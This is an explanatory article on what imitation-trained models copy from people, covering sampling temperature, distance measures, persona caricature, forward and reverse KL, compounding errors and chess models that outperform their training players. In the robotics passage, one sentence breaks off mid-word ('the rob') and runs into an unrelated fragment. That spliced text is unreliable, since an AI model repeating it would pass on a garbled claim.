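# Do models trained to imitate people copy the average human, the best human or a caricature?

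## What could it mean for a model to copy people?

Imitation training teaches a computer model to predict or reproduce recorded human behaviour. The record is often text, and the model then learns to predict the next word, but chess games or survey answers can also be used. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first learn this way from trillions of words that people mostly wrote for one another.

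The people a model learns from disagree, and some are much better than others at what they were doing. So a model that copies "people" might resemble a random person among them, the average person, the most capable person, or an exaggerated version of some group. These models would give different answers to questions on which people differ, but the same answer to any question that nearly everyone gets right, which makes them easy to confuse.

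### How a language model produces an answer

A language model treats text as a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, writes the probability of a whole passage as the product of these steps:

P(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

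Training adjusts the model's parameters to make each token that came next in the text a little more probable. Over the whole body of text, this minimises the average of −log P(next token), which amounts to minimising a KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's probability distribution is from that of the text. The formula doesn't measure whether a sentence is true, so a high probability marks a continuation as "typical, not correct", in Aboulalaâ's phrase.

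The model outputs a probability for each possible next token, and a separate step picks one at random according to those probabilities. A token with probability 0.45 is picked 45% of the time. The chosen token joins the text, the model computes new probabilities, and the process repeats. If nobody changes the probabilities before the random pick, the resulting texts follow exactly the distribution the model has learned.

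Usually somebody does tamper with them. The commonest adjustment is temperature, a setting T that raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

p_T(i) = p(i)^(1/T) / Σⱼ p(j)^(1/T)

At a temperature (T) of 1, the model's token probabilities are unchanged. Lowering T below 1 moves probability from rare tokens to common ones, which is called sharpening. Near 0, the model almost always returns the mode, the most probable token. Many systems also remove the least probable tokens before sampling, because even a small chance of error at each step adds up over a long text. If implausible tokens together hold 3% of the probability at each step, a 500-token text will almost certainly contain at least one, and everything after it builds on the mistake.

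These settings matter to anyone trying to find out what a model has copied, but users of commercial models cannot always choose them. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4* says that the model accepts a temperature only at its default reasoning effort, "none", and that requests setting one at any higher effort fail. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) warn that setting the temperature on Claude Haiku 5.5, launched in October 2026, can return an error.

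### From base model to assistant

The first and longest stage of training, pretraining, produces a base model, which continues text and does little else on command. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, shows a base model treating an instruction as text to complete. Developers turn a base model into an assistant through post-training, usually in several stages.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes first and is still imitation. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes it as keeping the next-token objective and applying it to pairs of prompts and responses. Preference tuning follows, using judgements about which of two answers is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a second model to predict those judgements, then reward the language model for answers that score well. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on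 the judged pairs, without a second model. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses a program to check answers instead of relying on preference judgements. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives mathematics and code generation as its typical uses.

From preference tuning onwards, the model is trained to produce what a judge prefers or a checker accepts, rather than what somebody wrote. But these later stages build on what the model learned by imitation. Reinforcement learning "cannot reinforce an attempt the model never makes", according to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on this kind of training. The book also notes that developers of reasoning models and agents often skip preference tuning.

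Real recipes are messier than the sequence suggests. Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a useful case because its makers published the data and the intermediate models for every stage. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that they deliberately put instructions and written-out reasoning into the last parts of the base model's training, so even this base model has seen a fair amount of assistant-like text. In SFT, the "Think" version of Olmo 3 learned from about 2.3 million reasoning examples, which Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, trace to two other language models. The prediction objective therefore trained it to copy those models at that stage, rather than people directly. A separate line, RL-Zero, goes straight from the base model to RLVR, which lets researchers see what reinforcement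 learning does on its own.

### One question, 100 people

Suppose 100 people answer a multiple-choice question. Fifty choose A, 30 choose B and 20 choose C, and B is correct. Someone then asks a model the same question 100 times and counts its answers.

A faithful copy is a model whose answers have the same distribution as the people's. Asked the question 100 times, it returns A about 50 times, B about 30 times and C about 20 times, though chance can easily shift the count of A by five in either direction. Each answer is like that of a person picked at random from the hundred. About 30 of the answers are correct, the same share as among the people. A pollster, for example, wants a model that is wrong as often as people are, even when that is 70 times out of 100.

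A model that copies the centre, meaning the most common answer, returns A all 100 times and is wrong every time. Lowering the sampling temperature turns the faithful copy into this one. At T = 0.5, the faithful copy's probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% become roughly 66%, 24% and 10%, and near T = 0 the model returns almost nothing but A.

A model that copies the best member returns B 100 times. Identifying the best member requires a standard, which here is giving the correct answer and in chess is winning. On a question about taste or politics, there may be no standard that everyone accepts, and then it is unclear who the best member would be.

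"Average" can mean at least three things here. It can mean the most common answer, which is A. It can mean the answer of a person picked at random, which is A only half the time. Or it can mean the arithmetic mean, which exists only if the answers are numbers and not, for example, names of cities. If A, B and C are 10, 20 and 40, the mean is 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 20 + 0.2 × 40 = 19. Nobody gave that answer, but it is closer to the correct value of 20 than the answers that 70 of the people gave.

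A model that always gives the most common answer behaves like almost nobody. Take ten questions like this one and suppose, for simplicity, that people's answers to them are independent. The chance that a given person picks the most common answer all ten times is 0.5¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. Real people's answers are correlated, so a model that instead draws each answer independently at random can match the distribution of human answers on each question and still never produce a set of answers that one person would give.

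### Measuring the distance from the crowd

To check for a faithful copy, one has to compare whole distributions. A common tool is total variation distance. If H(i) is the share of humans who give answer i and M(i) is the model's share, then

TVD = ½ × Σᵢ |H(i) − M(i)|

The result runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions with no answer in common. It equals the share of the model's answers that would have to change to match the people's distribution. For the model that always returns A, the distance is ½ × (|0.5 − 1| + |0.3 − 0| + |0.2 − 0|) = 0.5, so 50 of its 100 answers would have to become B or C.

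| What the model copies | A | B | C | Correct | Distance from the people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A random member (faithful copy) | 50 | 30 | 20 | 30 | 0 |
| The most common answer | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| The best member | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0.7 |

The model with the perfect score matches the people least closely. Skill and fidelity are separate, so a test of one can be badly misleading about the other. A score can also be misleading about the kind of skill a model has. If A had been the correct answer, the model that copies the majority would also have scored 100, and scoring more answers to this question would not have distinguished it from a copy of the best member. Whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right is a separate question, which researchers study with measures such as expected calibration error.

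Distances also need a point of comparison. A model that ignored the question and spread its answers evenly over A, B and C would be only 0.17 away from these people, much closer than either the majority copy or the best-member copy. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark built from 20 datasets of human answers, includes this comparison in its score. A uniform guess gets 0 and a perfect match gets 100. Under the basic form of its formula, the model that always answers A would get −200. Of the 45 models tested, the best scored 40.8 and ten scored below zero. Chance also adds some distance when the sample is small. With only 100 draws, even a perfect copy of the people in the example will typically be about 0.05 away from them.

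### Adding a group label

A caricature has to be of someone, so suppose that the 100 people belong to two groups of 50, X and Y. In X, 60% answer A, 24% answer B and 16% answer C. In Y, the shares are 40%, 36% and 24%. Across both groups, 50 people still answer A, 30 answer B and 20 answer C. The groups really do differ, with a total variation distance of 0.20 between them.

Suppose a researcher uses persona prompting, which means asking the model to answer as a person with a given description, in this case a member of X or of Y. The model's answers may also differ by group. *CoMPosT* (Cheng, Piccardi and Yang, 2023) defines a caricature as a simulation in which the group is distinguishable from a default person and the traits that distinguish it are exaggerated. Meeting only the first condition is not a fault, since opinions on some topics do vary a great deal between groups.

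| | Group X (A / B / C, %) | Group Y (A / B / C, %) | Distance between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60 / 24 / 16 | 40 / 36 / 24 | 0.20 |
| Caricature | 70 / 18 / 12 | 30 / 42 / 28 | 0.40 |
| Model without group differences | 50 / 30 / 20 | 50 / 30 / 20 | 0 |

The caricature doubles the gap between the groups, yet its pooled answers are 50, 30 and 20, exactly matching the population. Even a model in which every member of X answers A and no member of Y does can pass this test. Comparing each simulated group with its real counterpart is better, but the size of the error doesn't show whether a model exaggerates or flattens the differences between groups. The caricature and the model that ignores the labels are both 0.10 away from the real X and 0.10 away from the real Y. To tell them apart, one has to divide the gap between the simulated groups by the gap between the real ones. The result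 here is 2 for the caricature and 0 for the model that ignores the labels.

Sharpening alone can exaggerate the difference between groups. If a model matched both groups exactly, sampling from it at a temperature of 0.5 would widen the gap from 0.20 to about 0.35. A temperature near 0 would close the gap, because A is the most common answer in both groups.

*Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) ran a version of this exercise on real survey data. The study took 59 questions about economic matters from the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel, each with four options. Three base models and their post-trained counterparts answered each question 100 times in free text, with and without a group label such as "Republican" or "Protestant". Another language model then assigned each reply to one of the options, which introduced some error, since it agreed with a human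 annotator on only 74% of a test sample. Even so, the base model was closer to the people than its post-trained counterpart in all three pairs. The average distance was between 0.25 and 0.27 for the base models and between 0.37 and 0.46 for the post-trained models. An even spread over the four options would have scored 0.27, so on this measure the base models were at best slightly better than a blind guess. They did better on a measure that uses the order of the options to count a near miss as a smaller error.

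Base models shrank the distances between groups to about 70% of their real size. Post-trained models roughly doubled those distances, which counts as caricature under the ratio test.

The post-trained models retained at least some information about how people answer. When Grief-Albert and colleagues asked the larger post-trained Olmo model to state the percentages directly, its average distance from the people was 0.19, compared with 0.43 when it answered as one participant after another. A model can thus describe a group's answers fairly well but fail to reproduce them when it responds as individual participants, and an experimenter who asks only for the description will not notice the failure.

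## What does the training objective itself tell a model to copy?

Training adjusts a model's parameters to minimise its loss, a number that measures how badly its outputs fit the recorded behaviour. We can therefore ask, before running any experiment, how a model with the lowest possible loss would behave. The answer depends on both the data and how the loss is calculated.

Take the 100 people again, in the version where 50 answer 10, 30 answer 20 and 20 answer 40. Suppose the model must return a single number m, and the loss is the squared difference between m and each person's answer a. The average loss then splits into two parts:

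average of (a − m)² = variance of the answers + (mean of the answers − m)²

The model can't change the variance, so it does best by returning the mean, 19. If the loss instead counts every inexact answer as one error, the model does best by returning 10, the most common answer.

Language models are trained on a different loss, cross-entropy, which is the average of −log of the probability the model gave each actual answer. With natural logarithms, the lowest average loss on these 100 people is 1.03, and only the probabilities 50%, 30% and 20% achieve it. Sharpening them to 66%, 24% and 10% raises the loss to about 1.1, and putting 90% on the most common answer and 5% on each of the others raises it to 1.55. A model that is certain of the most common answer has an infinite loss, because half of the people gave answers it assigned zero probability.

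So the pretraining objective rewards a faithful copy, rather than the average answer or the best one. Aboulalaâ adds that the choice of loss is less arbitrary than it looks, because the logarithmic loss is, up to rescaling, the only one that has its unique minimum at the true distribution and depends only on the probability the model assigned to what actually happened. The second property allows the loss on a long text to split into one term per token.

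### Forward and reverse KL divergence

Cross-entropy is a KL divergence plus a constant (the 1.03 above) that no model can change. But KL divergence has a direction. Write P for the distribution of people's behaviour and Q for the model's:

Forward KL: D(P‖Q) = Σₓ P(x) × log( P(x) / Q(x) )

Reverse KL: D(Q‖P) = Σₓ Q(x) × log( Q(x) / P(x) )

Cross-entropy training minimises the forward KL divergence. If the model is flexible enough for its distribution Q to equal the human distribution P, the direction of the divergence makes no difference, because both directions are zero only when Q equals P. The direction matters a lot when the model is too limited to match P exactly.

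The forward version weights each term by how often people do x. A model therefore incurs an enormous loss if it gives almost no probability to something people often do. Wasting some probability on things nobody does adds to the loss only by leaving less probability for what people do. This makes the model mass-covering, meaning that it spreads its probability over everything in the data and the gaps in between. The reverse version weights each term by how often the model does x, so it heavily penalises behaviour that people would rarely or never show, but doesn't directly penalise leaving out some of what they do. This is called mode-seeking, because a limited model does best by settling on one peak of the data. *f-GAIL* (2020), a method that learns which divergence to use for imitation, describes the two directions similarly.

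Imitation training uses the forward direction for a practical reason. The forward direction requires only samples of what people did, which records of human behaviour contain. The reverse direction requires P(x) for the model's own outputs, and nobody knows how likely people were to write a particular new sentence. The KL penalty in reinforcement learning avoids this difficulty because it replaces people with another model, which can compute the probability.

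### Drivers passing an obstacle

Suppose half the drivers steer around an obstacle on the left, at −1, and half on the right, at +1. Within each half, the steering follows a bell curve with a spread (standard deviation) of 0.1. The obstacle fills the space from −0.5 to +0.5, so its nearest edge is five standard deviations from each group's average, and practically no driver hits it.

A model that returns one steering value and minimises squared error returns 0 and hits the obstacle every time.

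Now suppose the model is a single bell curve. Forward KL is lowest when the curve has the same mean and variance as the data. The mean is 0 and the variance is 1² + 0.1² = 1.01, which gives a spread of about 1. If the model steers by drawing at random from this curve, it hits the obstacle 38% of the time. In another 14% of draws it swerves more than 1.5 to one side, further than almost any of the drivers.

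Minimizing reverse KL puts the same kind of curve on one side, for example centered at +1 with a spread of 0.1. Only half of the drivers go right, so the model's probability density there is twice theirs. The logarithm of that ratio is ln 2, so the reverse KL is about 0.69.

| Model | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Draws that hit the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wide curve at 0 | 1.6 | 18 | 38% |
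| One narrow curve at +1 | 99 | 0.69 | almost none |
| Narrow curves at both −1 and +1 | 0 | 0 | almost none |

A model flexible enough to have two peaks keeps both under either objective. The collision happens when a mass-covering objective is used to train a model too simple to have two peaks.

The example is adapted from *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (Ke, Choudhury and colleagues, 2019), in which a racing driver passes an obstacle and the learner is a bell curve of fixed spread. With the spread fixed, minimising forward KL is the same as minimising squared error, so this learner averages the routes on either side and drives straight at the obstacle. Ke and colleagues argue for reverse KL because one good way past an obstacle is enough, and in their tests it settled on one of the demonstrated modes while the alternatives interpolated between them. Their argument is sound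 for driving but would be a poor one for forecasting traffic, where a model that predicts every car will pass on the right misses the half that pass on the left.

The obstacle example is mathematically correct, but it explains little about the rob                                                        models tested by Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025). Roboticists have long suspected that real data often have several peaks, and gave this as a reason for replacing plain regression, which minimises squared error, with generative models that can represent those peaks. *Much Ado About Noising* compared the two kinds of model on 28 robot benchmarks, using the same network architecture for both. Regression matched the generative models on most tasks and fell clearly behind only on a few that need high precision. The team also looked for separate peaks in situations chosen to produce them,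 such as a robot about to push a T-shaped block that it could approach equally well from either side. The generative model's actions formed a single cluster. Averaging 64 of its proposed actions lowered the success rate on that task only from 97% to 95%, although averaging should be disastrous if the actions lay on both sides of an obstacle. These results describe what the trained models did, and don't show that the people who demonstrated the tasks all acted alike.

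A language model can easily avoid this trap at a single step. It can give "left" and "right" 50% each and nothing to any other word, since no token is the average of the two. Long passages are harder because there are too many possible texts for the model to fit them all. Forward KL still favours covering everything people write, even if that means giving some probability to text that nobody would write. Aboulalaâ connects this direction of the divergence with language models' tendency to hallucinate, or produce fluent falsehoods.

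### Working out who is writing

A faithful copy of everybody sounds like a random person. That is true of the first few words, but a text soon gives its author away. If a indexes the possible authors, the ideal prediction is

P(next | text so far) = Σₐ P(a | text so far) × P(next | a, text so far)

The first factor is the posterior probability that author a is writing, given the text so far. By Bayes' rule, it is proportional to how common such authors are multiplied by how likely they were to write that text.

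Suppose there are two equally common kinds of author. Careful ones get 90% of arithmetic questions right and careless ones 50%. Before seeing any of an author's answers, the best prediction is a 70% chance that the next one will be right, although no author is right 70% of the time. After four wrong answers in a row, the author is almost certainly careless (99.8%), and the prediction falls to 50%. After four right answers, it rises to about 87%. A model with the lowest possible loss would therefore get about half the answers wrong after a run of four wrong ones, even if it could work out every answer, because that is how often the authors of such pages make mistakes.

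Conditioning on earlier answers also makes simulated people more coherent. If a model answers ten questions in one continuous text, each answer depends on the ones before it, so an ideal predictor answers all ten either as a careful person would or as a careless person would. If it gets the questions separately, it simulates a new random author for each answer.

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, found evidence of this kind of inference in a small model trained to predict the next character in records of 16 million online chess games. The training records contained the moves but not the players' ratings. Karvonen trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the network's internal activations, to tell players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050. The probe was right 90.5% of the time, against 69.3%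 for the same probe on an untrained network.

The estimate of skill also affected play. The model won about 70% of its games against the weakest level of the chess program Stockfish from the normal starting position, but only 17% when the games began with 20 random moves. One explanation is that random moves look like those of a terrible player, so the model played like one. Karvonen then added a "skill vector" to the model's activations, calculated by subtracting their average in weak players' games from their average in strong players' games. The win rate after random openings rose to 43%, recovering about half of the drop. Positions after random moves are also unfamiliar, which may explain some of the drop.

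It is less settled whether large language models do anything close to Bayes' rule. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) notes that researchers often treat learning from a prompt as approximate Bayesian inference, and cites one study that disputes this view. The formula describes what the objective rewards, but a trained network may achieve that by other means, or only partly.

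### Predictors and imitators

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, responds to the idea that a model trained on human text must level off at human intelligence. He argues that OpenAI's GPT language models may need abilities that people lack if predicting people well requires working out who they are and what they will get wrong.

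The argument begins with cases where predicting a text is harder than writing it. Someone can write "10403, 101, 103" by multiplying the primes 101 and 103, but predicting the last two numbers from the first requires factoring 10403. Yudkowsky grants that no GPT will manage this for large primes, but the loss keeps falling for any model that gets better at it. Less artificial texts can also be harder to predict than to write. The results section of a scientific paper records what an experiment found, so predicting it would require knowing how the experiment came out. An author may also spend hours on a passage that the model has to predict in a fixed number of computational steps per token.

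Predicting which mistakes a particular person will make requires understanding that person's thinking fairly well. An actress who understood it could play the person, mistakes included, without being prone to the mistakes herself. In a related example, Yudkowsky describes an actress who learns to play each of the drunks in a bar. She has to learn how each one slurs and stumbles, but she doesn't have to be drunk, and being drunk would probably make her worse at it. Yudkowsky concludes that a GPT's task is "harder than being an actual human", and that it would be surprising if GPTs solved it by thinking as humans do.

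The argument establishes that the objective has no ceiling at human ability, and most of the critics who commented on the essay accept this. But it doesn't establish that any particular model exceeds human ability. For example, a model that cannot factor 10403 keeps its loss down by spreading probability over numbers that look like plausible factors. When it writes a list of factored numbers itself, the factors will usually be wrong, whereas the human author's were always right, so the model performs worse than the humans even though its training task is harder than being human. The incentive to improve may also be weak, since the total loss weights each kind of context by how often it occurs, and such lists are rare.

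One commenter objected that Yudkowsky's essay doesn't fully support its title. GPTs are trained to predict, but the training objective alone can't settle whether training produces a predictor rather than an imitator or a simulator. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, draws the same distinction. According to the theory of predictive coding, the brain also learns by constantly predicting its next sensory input, yet few people would conclude that a human being is nothing but a sense-data predictor. The comparison counts against Yudkowsky's title and also against using "next-token predictor" as a dismissal.

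People also disagree less about behaviour here than the word "imitator" suggests. A perfect predictor, sampled at a temperature of 1, produces the text that people would have produced, whether the system inside resembles the author or an actress playing the author. The two kinds of system would behave differently only if something changed the role.

Chess offers a way to test for that difference. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) studied Maia-2, a model that predicts the move a human of a given rating would make. The researchers collected more than a million positions in which Maia-2 predicts a blunder when the rating setting is low and the best move when it is high, then compared the network's internal states on the same board at different settings. Linear probes for 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, were about 96% accurate at every setting, so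 the network still represented such threats when it was set to play like a novice and predicted a blunder.

Jiao and colleagues froze the whole network except the last layer, which converts internal states into moves, and retrained that layer to pick the best move. At the lowest ratings, below 1200, the share of best moves rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. A last layer trained only on the network's expert-level states still picked the best move 80% of the time when applied to its novice-level states. So the network's internal states contained most of the information needed for the better move even when it played the worse one.

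But each retrained layer learned to handle only one concept, and mostly did worse than the original on positions that depended on others. Maia-2 already found the better moves at its highest setting, so the retraining didn't produce play beyond that of the strongest players it imitates. Maia-2 also learned from players of all ratings, and a model trained only on novices might have no unused expert knowledge. Jiao and colleagues warn that the result doesn't show that language models work the same way.

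### Errors that compound

Everything so far assumes a model with the lowest possible loss. Real models have limited parameters and data, so their predictions are always somewhat wrong. The training loss measures this error on contexts that people produced. When a model writes or acts on its own, it predicts from contexts that it produced itself, including its earlier mistakes.

This problem has a long history in robotics, where researchers call imitation training on recorded actions behaviour cloning. A cloned driver drifts slightly towards the edge of the road. The human drivers in the data seldom went there, so the model has little idea of how to steer back, and the next error is likely to be larger. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that in the worst case the resulting cost grows with the square of the length of the task. As Ross, Gordon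 and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate the result, if a model errs with probability ε on the situations its expert meets, then over T steps

cost of the model ≤ cost of the expert + T²ε

where each step costs at most 1. The bound is tight, meaning that there are tasks on which the extra cost really does grow this way. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) explains the square as the inability to get back on track after a mistake. An error at step 1 spoils all T steps, an error at step 2 spoils T − 1, and so on.

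If a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of error at each step, and an error spoils that step and every later one, a 100-step task has 4.9 spoiled steps on average and a 200-step task has 18.8. If each error spoiled only its own step, the averages would be 0.1 and 0.2.

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, which lets the model act, asks the expert what they would have done in each situation the model reached, and trains the model on the answers. If the expert can recover from the model's mistakes within a few steps, the total extra error then grows only in proportion to T. But DAgger needs an expert who is available to answer, and the people who wrote a trillion words of text can't be asked.

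In text, the mechanism can combine with the model's inference about who is writing. In the earlier example with two kinds of author, a single wrong answer lowers the probability that the author is careful from 50% to 17%, and the chance that the next answer is right from 70% to 57%. This shift is correct in an ideal predictor, because the wrong answer was part of a faithful sample of what careless authors write. But a flawed predictor can make a mistake that no author would have made, and then treat it as evidence about who is writing.

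Language models can write thousands of coherent tokens, although for years the quadratic bound made behaviour cloning look unsuitable for long sequences. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 result that partly explains this. If the model family contains the true distribution, training with the logarithmic loss brings the model's distribution over *whole sequences* close to the people's. The rate depends on the amount of data and the richness of the family, but not on the length of the sequences. The token losses add up to the loss on the entire sequence, so the training objective already accounts for an error that would ruin the rest of the text.

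The condition is strong, because no network contains the exact distribution of human text. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that when it fails, error can again depend on length. Even if the best model in the family is a small distance from the human distribution, next-token training can return a model whose distance is larger by a factor that grows in proportion to the length. Distance here is the squared Hellinger distance, which is related to total variation distance. No other loss that adds up errors token by token can avoid this in general. A different estimator could, but it would take too much computation to be practical. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) reports experiments consistent with this result. Cloned policies got markedly worse on longer tasks when the model could not fully represent its expert, whereas earlier tests in which it could had shown little effect of length. These findings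 suggest that limited capacity is a more basic cause of compounding errors than limited data.

Imitation is harder when actions are continuous, like the angle of a steering wheel, because a model can never match an angle exactly, as it often can a word. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that the error of a smooth, deterministic imitator can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even if the expert is also smooth and deterministic and the system being controlled naturally settles down after a disturbance. In a simulation built to be hard in this way, every cloned policy eventually did worse than random inputs and worse than no input at all, although its predictions on the expert's own data were good.

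Committing to several actions at a time, which roboticists call action chunking, reduced the damage in that simulation. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) traces the benefit to predicting actions from earlier states. In its analysis, the error of a policy that uses only the present state can grow over H steps as 2^H. Chunks of k actions lower the bound to about (k + 1)^(H/k). For 40 steps and chunks of eight, the bound falls from about a trillion to about 59,000, which is still large.

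All of these results take the expert's behaviour as the standard, but people make random slips, and a faithful copy reproduces them. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) study how to match the expert without the slips, using a model in which the expert acts properly with probability 1 − η at each of H steps and otherwise does something random. In the worst case, the number of recordings needed to match the clean expert grows as (1 − η) to the power −(H + 2), even if the learner knows exactly how the noise works. At a 5% error rate, that factor is about 190 over 100 steps and about 150 billion over 500. Only 0.6% of the 100-step recordings are free of slips at that rate, so the later stages of a clean run hardly ever appear in the data.

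Asking the expert about the learner's own attempts removes the exponential here too. For language models, this method is called on-policy distillation. A student model writes text, and a teacher model supplies its own probabilities for each next token of that text. Sriraman and colleagues tried it on school mathematics problems with a teacher sampled at a temperature of 4, which made the teacher erratic. Their version clearly outperformed training on the teacher's written solutions. The method needs a teacher to consult at every step, which a model trained on people's writing doesn't have. But when people's mistakes on a question are spread across many different wrong answers, lowering the temperature can remove some of them without a teacher.

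## When does a model outperform the people it learned from?

If a chess player usually finds the right move but sometimes slips at random, a model trained to copy the player can do better by always choosing the player's most common move in each position, which leaves out the slips. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) uses its title as the term for cases like this, in which a model trained by imitation scores higher than every individual who produced its data.

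To define this exactly, write fᵢ(y | x) for the probability that contributor i gives answer y in situation x, and r(x, y) for the score of that answer. Let R(f) be the average score of answers drawn from f, over all the situations in a test. A model f̂ transcends its k contributors if

R(f̂) > max( R(f₁), …, R(f_k) )

The model is compared with each person's result over the whole test, so it can outperform the people it learned from even if every answer it gives is one that some person also gave.

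### Why a faithful copy cannot win

Zhang and colleagues first consider an ideal model with unlimited data and no limit on what it can represent. They assume that all contributors face the same situations and that each is equally likely to have supplied any recorded answer. Under these assumptions, they prove that a model sampled at temperature 1 can't outperform the best contributor.

1. In situation x, the data contain each answer as often as the contributors give it on average, which is f̄(y | x) = (1/k) × Σᵢ fᵢ(y | x).
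2. Cross-entropy is lowest when the model's probabilities equal these frequencies, so f̂ = f̄.
3. Sampling from f̄ amounts to picking a contributor at random and giving that person's answer. The model's score is therefore the average of the contributors' scores, R(f̂) = (1/k) × Σᵢ R(fᵢ).
4. An average can't exceed the largest number in it.

If three players find the best move 30%, 40% and 50% of the time, their faithful copy finds it 40% of the time.

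### Low temperature as a vote

Near temperature 0, the model returns the answer with the highest average probability among the contributors. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a majority vote, although the winning answer needs only a plurality. They prove that a model beats its best contributor at every sufficiently low temperature if and only if always giving the winning answer would.

Suppose 40% of players find the best move in a chess position and six other moves get 10% each. A model that has learned these frequencies finds the best move 40% of the time when sampled at temperature 1. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them, which raises the rate to 0.16 / (0.16 + 6 × 0.01), or 73%. If the model always picks its most likely move, it finds the best move every time.

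In another position, 40% of players again find the best move, but 45% make the same tempting mistake and three other moves get 5% each. A model that always plays the most common move would make that mistake every time.

| Temperature | Best move found, mistakes scattered | Best move found, one mistake shared by 45% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 43% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 38% |
| near 0 | 100% | 0% |

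A slightly lower temperature still helps a little in the second position, because it removes the rare mistakes before the tempting one takes over.

To beat every individual player, the model must also learn from players who make mistakes in different positions. Suppose the best move is always the most common one, chosen by 40% of players. If the same 40% choose it every time, each of them scores 100%, and a model that plays the most common move can only equal them. If a different 40% choose it each time, every player scores about 40% over a long test, while the model scores 100%.

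A model can outperform the person it learned from, even if it learned from only one, when that person's errors are random. Suppose a player chooses at random among 30 legal moves 99% of the time and plays the best move otherwise. The best move then has a probability of 4.3% and every other move 3.3%. The most likely move is therefore always the best one, although it would take a lot of data to detect such a small difference.

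The vote also counts probabilities rather than first choices. Imagine one player who picks a bad move 55% of the time and the best move 45%, and another who does the same with a different bad move. Each player's favourite move is wrong, but averaging their probabilities makes the best move the most likely, at 45% against 27.5% for each bad move.

### Shared mistakes

Voting works when wrong answers are scattered, so that none of them is more common than the right one. Independent errors usually scatter, but errors with a common cause pile up on the same answer. *Odds Law*, a theoretical paper on how groups of problem-solvers become reliable, contains a theorem about the simplest case, a vote in which each voter is either right or wrong. In *Odds Law* (2026), S stands for whatever the voters have in common on a question and p(S) for the chance that each of them is right given S. As the number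 of voters grows,

P(majority wrong) → P( p(S) < ½ )

Suppose players are right 70% of the time in nine positions out of ten, but only 30% of the time in the tenth, which contains a trap. Each player is right 66% of the time overall. A very large committee is right in 90% of positions, and adding voters never raises that further. If the trap lowered the players' accuracy only to 55%, a large enough committee would get those positions right too.

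A related formula shows how correlation reduces the benefit of adding voters. If any two voters' results have a correlation of γ, the vote share of n voters varies as much as that of n / (1 + (n − 1)γ) independent voters. At a correlation of 0.1, a million voters are equivalent to about ten independent ones.

Chess players share mistakes. Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues, in *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, trained nine networks to predict the moves of players rated from 1100 to 1900 on Lichess, a free chess site. When a player made a terrible blunder, such as leaving the queen to be captured, Maia predicted that exact move more than a quarter of the time. In one position, the networks predict that players rated below about 1500 will make a tempting but wrong pawn move, so a vote among those players would choose it too.

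Jiao and colleagues chose their million positions because all of them are traps of this kind for low-rated players, so the number doesn't show how common such traps are. On balance, voting seems to help at these levels. Anderson and colleagues report that each Maia plays better than the players it was trained on, and compare it to a committee whose members' idiosyncratic mistakes average out.

A group's majority vote can be less accurate than its best member. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 language models on multiple-choice questions. The models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions. The voters in this study were models, but shared errors affect a vote among people in the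 same way.

### Learning chess from weak players

Zhang and colleagues tested their theory by training ChessFormer, a network with 50 million parameters, on games drawn from the roughly one billion played on Lichess from January to October 2023. They trained separate models on games between players rated at most 1000, 1300 or 1500. Each model learned to predict the next character in games written as text, without seeing the board or being told the rules. The team measured each model's strength over 100 games against each of three levels of Stockfish, whose ratings came from games against Maia. A model lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five tries.

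Sampling temperatures ranged from 0.001 to 1.5. At 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500, well above every player in their data. They exceeded these rating caps only at low temperatures, as the theory predicts. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 never exceeded its cap.

Most of the gain came from a few positions. The team compared the moves that the 1000 model played in 100 games at temperature 0.001 with 100 alternatives sampled at temperature 1 from the same positions. By Stockfish's estimate, the low-temperature moves raised the chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points on average, and by more than five in some positions. The share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice rose from 22.6% to 29.6%. This fits the idea that a weak player often plays reasonably until one serious blunder, which other players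 would not have made.

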